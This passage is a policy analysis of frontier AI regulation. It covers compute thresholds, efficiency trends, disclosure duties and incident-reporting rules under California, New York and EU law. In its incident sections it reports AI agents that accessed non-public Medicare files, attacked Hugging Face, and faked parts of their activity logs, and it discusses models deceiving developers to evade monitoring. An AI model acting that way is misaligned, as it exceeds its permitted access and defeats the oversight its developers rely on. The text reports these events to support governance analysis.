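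Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread this widely, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading developers would still need special rules because new dangers will tend to appear there first. A company-based law could also help a little by requiring large developers to watch for small firms that collect training data by sending millions of questions to their services. It would do nothing about a firm that started from weights anyone can download.

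A retailer with $40 billion in sales might spend $1.2 billion a year developing a general-purpose assistant. Its best model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is unremarkable. The state laws would not cover the retailer because the model is below 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover it on spending alone, and Anthropic's framework would cover it because it passes both the compute and spending tests. The retailer could afford to comply, but regulators would have to use scarce expert time on a company that poses little unusual risk.

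Sacks's complaint about the 10^25 figure applies better to this retailer than to a start-up. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt the retailer and still cover the companies training the largest models. But it would also exempt a rich company that found a way to build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the kind of company Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their spending test to catch.

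## Whether training compute still tracks capability and danger

If capability still rose closely with training compute, dangerous models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be rare. The case for compute thresholds depends on such models being rare, because a threshold doesn't work as a first filter if many dangerous models fall below it. People who would rather test models or regulate whole companies expect such models to become common.

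### How many models the thresholds catch

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. The forecast starts from the world's total compute for AI, which Kumar and Manning expected to grow about 4.1 times a year. That rate is a weighted average of 6.3 times a year, the growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 among models in Epoch AI's database, and 3.4 times a year, from a separate forecast based on chip supply. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, a choice they admit was subjective.

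They then assigned 40% of each year's compute to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided this compute among models of different sizes as developers had in earlier years. In 2023, for instance, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. They varied the largest run's share between 5% and 50%, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different inputs.

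They also tried a relative threshold, which covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year end | New models that year above the relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
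| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The gap looks wider than it is because the counts for the fixed thresholds are cumulative, while those for the relative threshold are yearly. In 2028 alone, the medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP and 34 above 10^26 FLOP, compared with 15 above the relative threshold.

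Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, so Kumar and Manning treat their medians as lower bounds. A model qualifies as notable through more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million, more than a million monthly users, leading test results or clear historical importance. The undercount should be modest at 10^25 FLOP, because a run of that size still costs a few million dollars and qualifies on cost alone. It is much larger at lower compute levels. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and classed only 156 as notable. Models that companies never disclose are missing at every size. The forecast also overcounts by including models that nobody offers in Europe, and possibly by including video generators, which may not be general-purpose under the AI Act.

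When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the true counts fell within every 90% range. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so this is a weak test.

A better count is Epoch AI's own, which lists 33 publicly disclosed models of at least 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that it can't rule out. The list ends in mid-2025, so it is roughly in line with the forecast of 45 by the end of that year. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Just twelve developers made the 33 models, which helps the case for regulating companies, since a regulator could know twelve companies well.

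The projections that Maldonado cites come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The paper uses the same database but starts by projecting the size of the largest run from spending on the biggest cluster, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the other models' compute is distributed below that run as it has been in the past. Its median projection is about 80 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's 47. By 2030 its scenarios range from about 60 to 500 models. The 2030 count depends more on how many notable models developers release than on how much they invest in the largest run.

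These are forecasts of a regulator's workload. A regulator would struggle to supervise 165 models even if each were exactly as capable as its training compute suggests. Whether dangerous models fall below the threshold depends more on how efficiently developers can train them.

### How fast a fixed threshold decays

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given capability, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses a 2024 estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold in a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on whether governments could still restrain AI development, reports several estimates, ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

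One difficulty is comparing models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Researchers can then compare the training compute of old and new models with the same C. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 1 (no progress) to 50.

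If the factor is r, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today takes 10^26 ÷ r^t after t years.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^20 |

If training a capability takes compute equal to the American threshold today, the compute needed therefore falls below the European threshold after about 25 months if efficiency grows threefold a year, or 15 months if it grows sixfold. The cost of training falls even faster because chips also improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If both trends continued, a capability that cost $70 million to train would cost about $800,000 three years later at the lower rate of efficiency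 growth, and about $100,000 at the higher rate.

Small developers may not get the full benefit, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. For models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have given a gain of about 20 times, less than the 32 times from ten years of better hardware. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between parameters and data. The smooth rate of 3 times a year therefore probably averages out a few large jumps, and a legislature can't schedule threshold cuts around future jumps.

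The same finding makes Barnett's worst case more remote. He warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A chip running at 10^14 FLOP per second completes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. If training efficiency triples every year, such a chip could train a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, within a year of running, in about nine and a half years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, that point would arrive in just under six years. It would take longer if efficiency gains shrink at small scales.

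### Reasoning models and GPT-5

In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that frontier AI laws were tied to a way of building models that was reaching its limits. Companies had improved their models mainly by pre-training on more data with more compute, but press reports suggested that the latest large runs had disappointed them. Caputo expected companies to turn to reasoning instead, which would allow more of them to reach the frontier. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP might then miss the real source of capability unless officials broadly interpreted the phrases "cumulative" compute and "used for its training". A few months later, the Commission's guidelines adopted a broad interpretation that counts compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private synthetic data.

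Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming. Epoch AI reports that the leading score on its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

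Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance, although Epoch AI bases that figure on limited data and says it varies by benchmark.

Suppose a developer plans to use 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 10^24 for post-training, then cuts pre-training tenfold. Its total falls to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer has counted all the compute the law requires, but its model is now far below the American threshold and barely above the European one.

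GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably trained with less compute. In Epoch's account, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and focused on a smaller model because post-training one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could spare. The compute comparison covers only the final training run, however, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute seems to have risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

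It isn't clear whether GPT-5 passed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which would leave GPT-5 below the threshold too. But the later analysis assumes that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26, and this suggests a total well above the threshold. The lower figure is estimated from benchmark scores, and such estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also assume that compute tracks capability, so nobody can use them to prove that it does.

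### Distillation and small models

A developer can distil reasoning by training a small model on solutions written by a large one. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of such solutions takes only 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), which tested models up to that size, reports that reinforcement learning usually works less well for them than distillation and takes much more compute.

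OpenAI's o4-mini, FIZ Karlsruhe's chosen example, shows what a small model can do. OpenAI hasn't said how it trained the model, but Epoch AI thinks training probably took less than 10^25 FLOP, given the model's small size. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, o4-mini scores 2.47 at its high setting, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.26 for Claude Opus 4. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so o4-mini was about eight months of progress ahead of GPT-4.5 and nearly five ahead of Claude Opus 4. It used perhaps a fifteenth of Claude Opus 4's training compute or less.

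This is the most direct evidence that compute no longer ranks models reliably, but it has limits. The scale reduces each model to a single number, and o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 spent different amounts of computation on their answers. If OpenAI generated private training data with a larger model, o4-mini's compute total under the European rules could be higher than its size suggests. A high average over mathematics, coding and general knowledge also doesn't show that a model can help someone make a weapon.

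### Computation after training

Developers and customers can also make a trained model more capable without increasing its training compute, by letting it reason for longer or by running it many times and keeping the best answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a direct answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, while a million tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10^17, a thousand times more.

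In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the threshold rules in the EU AI Act, Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary code and found that none attaches a duty to inference. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length, though these figures are illustrative and were not measured. The three American state laws, which the comparison leaves out, also set their thresholds by training compute alone.

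European law takes some account of inference. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data towards a model's training compute, and it can consider the model's use of tools. But a customer who uses a hundred times more compute to run a model than its developer used to test it doesn't trigger any duty by doing so.

Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might need large clusters, which governments could monitor. For the model above, generating a million tokens of reasoning takes one H100 about 17 minutes at 20% of its peak speed. Ten thousand attempts of that length would take about 2,800 H100 hours, which a small company could rent. Barnett's point holds only for dangers that need far more inference than this.

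Inference is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Whether new capabilities still appear first in the largest runs

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this and reply that somebody has to build the large model first. A developer can't distil a capability that no model has, and efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for abilities that already exist. On this view, a threshold only has to cover the first model with each new dangerous capability.

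The timing of new cyber abilities partly supports compute thresholds. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. New cyber abilities therefore seem to appear first at a few leading companies, which gives governments about half a year before anyone can download a similar model. But this evidence compares open models with closed ones, not small training runs with large ones, and it doesn't show how much compute either kind of model used.

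The largest training runs have not always produced the best models. Grok 4, from July 2025, had the largest run that Epoch AI knows of. It scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while GPT-5 scored 150.0 a month later, a difference of about two months of progress. Compute brought xAI close to the front, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that the company lacked its competitors' improved training methods.

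Epoch AI also notes that, in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or less than 6.3 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered nearly all of them, while one of 10^26 would have excluded most. A low enough compute threshold can therefore filter for leading models even when compute is a poor way to rank them. The American threshold of 10^26 was too high to do this for much of that period.

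Epoch AI expects compute to matter more again. Developers could quickly scale up the compute used for reinforcement learning because they started from a small base, but once it makes up a large share of training compute, further increases will require much larger runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but public data can't confirm the prediction yet. That month, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

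A rule that applied to any company with a large training run, and covered all of that company's capable models, would avoid some of these errors. OpenAI would have to assess o4-mini and GPT-5 regardless of how much compute each used, because it had also trained a model with more. The rule would still miss a small firm that had made a dangerous model by distillation and had never done a large training run.

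### Raising, lowering or indexing the threshold

A threshold can also rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's relative threshold does this, which keeps the number of new models it covers steady, at a median of 14 to 16 a year. They suggest that a regulator could fix the reference value for three months at a time so that developers would know the threshold in advance.

One company can abruptly shift a relative threshold, such as one set at a tenth of the largest training run. Before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. A regulator would have covered a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) in January and exempted it in April, even though the model was no safer. The regulator would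 also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

Barnett argues instead for a threshold that falls as efficiency improves. He wants governments to be able to prohibit training above it, which works only if models below it aren't dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If a relative threshold rises at that rate while the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed grows 15-fold each year.

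Lowering the threshold fixes this but creates a much larger workload. To keep up with a gain of 3 times a year, the American threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. The median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so more than that would probably exceed the lower threshold. If the gain were 6 times a year, the threshold would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which hundreds of models already exceed.

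Kumar and Manning say that whether a threshold should rise or fall depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A rising threshold suits a law meant to examine unfamiliar models, and a falling one suits a law against a known danger, such as help with a biological weapon. A legislature could use both, requiring a brief notification above the lower threshold and full testing above the higher one. That would work only if the notification had to cover specific dangers, because regulators could not tell from a compute total alone which of several hundred small models to test.

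### The data that would settle it

Better figures for training compute would help most. Providers already give the European Commission estimates when they notify it of models above 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission published these, even rounded and without names, researchers could check how well compute predicts benchmark scores without first inferring the compute from the scores. They would also need figures for models below the threshold, which providers don't have to report.

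Evaluators next need a common set of tests for dangerous abilities, given to models above and below the thresholds and repeated with different amounts of inference compute. Epoch AI's polls with Ipsos, which detected no increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who experienced cyber incidents, can't replace such tests, because a survey of ordinary users would be unlikely to detect a rare attack on a power grid.

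With both kinds of data, researchers could record the first model to pass each test and the least compute used by any later model that passed. If the first model to pass a test on biological weapons used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and another passed eighteen months later with 10^25, the compute needed would have fallen 30-fold, or nearly 10-fold a year. This rate would apply to the danger itself instead of to general ability. If several such tests showed the compute needed falling about 3-fold a year, a legislature could keep a threshold useful by revising it every year or two. If it fell about 50-fold a year, the compute needed for a capability would drop from the American threshold to below the European one in about seven months, and compute could no longer serve as the main filter for that danger.

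## The case for disclosure first

Lawmakers can require developers to reveal what they know about their models, even if lawmakers don't yet know exactly how compute relates to danger. They can then use that evidence to decide which safeguards to demand. California took this approach in SB 53, and New York and Illinois largely copied it.

### Trust but verify

The expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto calls this approach "trust but verify". In it, Bommasani and colleagues argue that government lacks the evidence to write detailed safety rules. The science of testing AI models is immature, and companies disclose little about their training data, safety practices, pre-release tests or the effects of their models after release. The companies already have much of this information, because they train the models and see what goes wrong. For now, a legislature should trust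 them to choose their own safeguards, but require them to publish what they do and give outsiders ways to check it.

The report supports this with case studies from consumer products and energy. Tobacco is a familiar example of what can happen without disclosure. Cigarette companies privately studied the harm from smoking for years while officials argued without seeing the research.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, calls the timing problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench methods that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Suppose a state had required every developer in 2024 to run a particular virology quiz. Once every leading model could pass the quiz, officials would learn nothing from it, yet companies would still have to run it. If the state had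 instead required developers to publish whatever tests they used, the disclosures would have changed as the tests improved.

The argument works only if the disclosures contain information officials didn't already have, somebody can check it, and a legislature has enough time to act between the first warning and a disaster. Singer and colleagues accept that California doesn't yet meet these conditions. They want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

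Some of the people who wrote SB 1047 and campaigned for it think the delay has already done too much harm. Pho (2026) interviewed Senator Wiener for *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article on the news site Mission Local. Wiener believes his vetoed bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the state could by now have been setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to prevent such incidents. Newsom's office replies that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. Nobody can know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, but it would have required audits and a means of shutting models down, neither of which SB 53 requires.

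### What developers have to disclose

The main duties differ in who sees the result. Engineers have to supply most of the content in every case.

| Disclosure | When | What engineers supply | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | Danger thresholds, tests, safeguards, security of weights | The public |
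| Report on each new model (California, New York) | By the time of release | Risk assessments and their results, for large developers | The public |
| Incident report (California, New York) | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York; 24 hours in both if life is in danger | A timeline and explanation, from logs | The state, or emergency authorities |
| Summary of risks from internal use (California, New York) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Assessments of models used inside the company | The state |
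| Technical documentation (EU) | Kept up to date | Design, training process, compute, energy use, test results | The AI Office, on request |
| Summary of training data (EU) | By the time of release | Data sources and the most heavily used websites | The public |

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, according to AGORA's copy of the law. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The developer must also comply with its framework, so a promise that was voluntary in 2025 became enforceable in 2026. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

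A useful framework needs precise engineering decisions. For cyberattacks, for example, someone has to choose the test, decide what score counts as dangerous, and specify what the company will do when a model reaches that score. National Law Review advises companies to assign an owner to each commitment and keep evidence of how test results affected decisions.

California and New York word their framework requirements slightly differently, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks as identical. California asks how a developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York official could use those words to object to a vague framework that California would probably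 accept.

Smaller frontier developers have much less to report about each new model than large ones do. They must give the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Most of this takes little technical expertise to write. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include all of this in a system card, the longer technical report that many companies already publish with a model.

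Neither state requires the report to include training compute, so the public may never learn the figure that brought a model under the law. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up that fails to publish its basic report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

The EU's basic duties, in Article 53 of the AI Act, give officials more information about how a company built its model. Providers of general-purpose models must document each model's design, training and testing, and the compute and energy used, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build products on the model separate information about its abilities and limits. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model has systemic risk. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their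 training data.

The Commission's template for that summary requires companies to list their main datasets and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content collected. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that collected text from two million domains would have to identify 200,000 of them from its web crawler's records. A copyright holder could use the list to see whether the company had collected text from a particular newspaper's site. The list wouldn't help much in judging whether the model could assist with a cyberattack. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

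### What only the state sees

California and New York keep incident reports out of public records. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. Writing one therefore requires logs good enough to reconstruct what the model did. Developers submit their California reports confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public will see only anonymised totals, in annual reports that begin on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York.

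California's 15 days run from the developer's discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't extend the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. In either state, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

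Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. In California a company can set a different reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. National Law Review reports that New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter.

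The wording of this duty creates a perverse incentive. A company must summarise "any assessment" it makes, but the reporting clause sets no minimum for how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a rule encourages companies to assess less. The framework partly offsets this, because the company must explain in it how it assesses internal use and then do what it promised.

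Arnold and Llerena also object to limits on sharing internal-use summaries. California's statute lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to other agencies, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. New York's statute lets its regulator pass on incident reports and summaries. Sharing the summaries matters because internal models are often more capable than public ones, and a federal security agency may be better able than a state office to judge the danger.

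Whistleblower protection can bring out information that a company fails to report or misreports. California forbids frontier developers to punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General or federal authorities about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

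The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A database engineer who notices a breach would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's Act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### The Medicare files

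On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. Many people would expect an AI incident law to cover this kind of event.

California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

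- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The clause on weights doesn't apply, because the agent opened a government's files and nobody is known to have stolen OpenAI's weights. Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The statutes include intangible property, so a lawyer could argue that stolen data counts, but it is hard to see how opening these files did that much damage. The loss-of-control clause requires only one injured person, but a loss of privacy is not a bodily injury.

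Arnold and Llerena applied the remaining clause, on deception, to the Hugging Face attack. They thought the attack arguably met the clause's requirements on deception and testing, but doubted that it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The case for covering the Medicare access is weaker, because an agent that finds an unprotected file and opens it hasn't necessarily deceived OpenAI. If the agent had disguised the access in its logs to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, that might meet the deception requirement, but someone would still have to show that the event raised the risk of a catastrophe.

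California officials read the definition narrowly. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR published evidence that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That evidence strengthens the argument that the agents deceived their developer. But the office didn't require a report on Hugging Face, so it is unlikely to require one on Medicare.

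EU law is less clear on whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these by their results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the agent had opened a French insurer's files, the loss of privacy might qualify on the last ground, but that is much harder to argue for Australian patients. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model. This deadline is the best argument for a report, although OpenAI could dispute that opening the files was serious enough.

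The deadlines below assume that the event qualified and that OpenAI learned of it at some point between 1 and 31 August.

| Rule | Does the definition cover it? | Deadline if it did |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | Between 16 August and 15 September |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not | Between 4 August and 3 September, had the Act been in force |
| EU Code of Practice, five-day rule | Arguable | Between 6 August and 5 September |

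The result on coverage would be the same under Illinois's law as under California's and New York's, but Illinois's law isn't in force yet either. New York's reporting deadline would have passed before OpenAI told Australia, whatever day in August the company learned of the access. California's would have passed by then only if the company had learned of it before 26 August. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, because the reports go to the state or to the AI Office.

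If the agent had altered a medical record and the wrong treatment had hurt one patient, a report would probably have been due as a loss of control causing injury. California and New York would therefore learn of the warning sign only after someone had been hurt.

The two months before August are a separate problem, because the deadlines run from discovery. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents may discover nothing and therefore owe no report. OpenAI proposed a partial answer on 22 August. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*, the company asked California to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. The Medicare access closely fits that description. A monitoring duty might have led OpenAI to find it sooner, but such an event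 still wouldn't be reportable unless the legislature also changed the definition.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) presents the request as a reversal by a company that had opposed the law. Diario TI is more cautious, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about fragmented regulation but didn't mention SB 53 by name.

### What disclosure has revealed so far

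The best measure of how much companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For its third edition, published in December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave each of 13 companies a point for every indicator it satisfied, out of 100. The indicators cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it after release. Bommasani worked on both the index and the California report.

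The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute and the effects of their models after release. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers changed some of the indicators and added companies they hadn't scored before, including xAI and DeepSeek.

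These results support the claim that voluntary disclosure is not enough. They don't show that SB 53 will solve the problem, since the scores predate the law and the law doesn't require companies to disclose their data or compute. A large developer could comply with SB 53 and still answer none of the index's questions on those subjects. The index gives credit for disclosing information, so a high score doesn't show that the information is correct or that the model is safe.

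SB 53's first year is a more direct test. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made its first allegation in February, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that OpenAI's classification of the model as High in cybersecurity should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which the company believed it could not. OpenAI also conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous".

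A clearer dispute followed in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sets risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company promised to place each new model in a tier for every category. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleges at least three breaches of SB 53 this year.

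OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it still describes as the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replies that this framework doesn't assess loss of control, the risk OpenAI's agents had made most obvious that summer. The allegation looks serious on the published facts, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks and summarise the assessments made under them. But OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally, and a court would have to decide whether the framework required it to publish them.

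The dispute is also some evidence that disclosure works. An outside group could compare OpenAI's promises with its system cards only because both were public, and it did not need access to the models to do so.

Disclosure under SB 53 contributed much less to public knowledge of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI voluntarily revealed its agents' role and let METR and Redwood Research investigate. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The Medicare access took place eight days before that period began. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or its own investigation had worked.

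At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. That uncertainty is damaging for a law meant to produce evidence. California's first annual incident report may help, but it could contain very few incidents if officials keep reading the definition of an incident as they did for Hugging Face.

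### Vague frameworks

Companies write the frameworks that the state judges them against. It is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini. The Midas Project considers many of the resulting standards inadequate.

Enforcement can make this worse. Suppose one company promises to test every model for loss of control and publish a tier, while another promises to "consider relevant risks". If neither runs the test, only the first has clearly broken its framework, and its lawyers may advise it to promise less next year. OpenAI already keeps some practices out of the governance framework it wrote for the law. When it announced that framework, it said its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements.

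Supporters can reply that early flexibility is deliberate, because officials need to see several approaches before they choose one. Publication also lets customers and researchers compare careful frameworks with vague ones. This defence is reasonable for the first year or two, but it weakens if the frameworks grow less specific. A legislature could prevent this without prescribing safeguards, by requiring every framework to name its tests, the results that would count as dangerous and the action that would follow. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail as one of the main choices California still has to make.

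### Trade secrets and security

A detailed safety report might help a competitor copy a method or show an attacker where a model is weak. Both state laws therefore let developers redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe and justify the redaction where possible, and keep the full text for five years.

Confidential reporting answers much of this objection. A company can tell the state how an agent escaped from a test environment without publishing instructions for everyone else. But the redaction clauses don't provide for an official to review what a company has removed, so a company could also use them to hide something embarrassing. Requiring companies to file the unredacted version with the state would reduce that risk, though the state would have to keep it secure.

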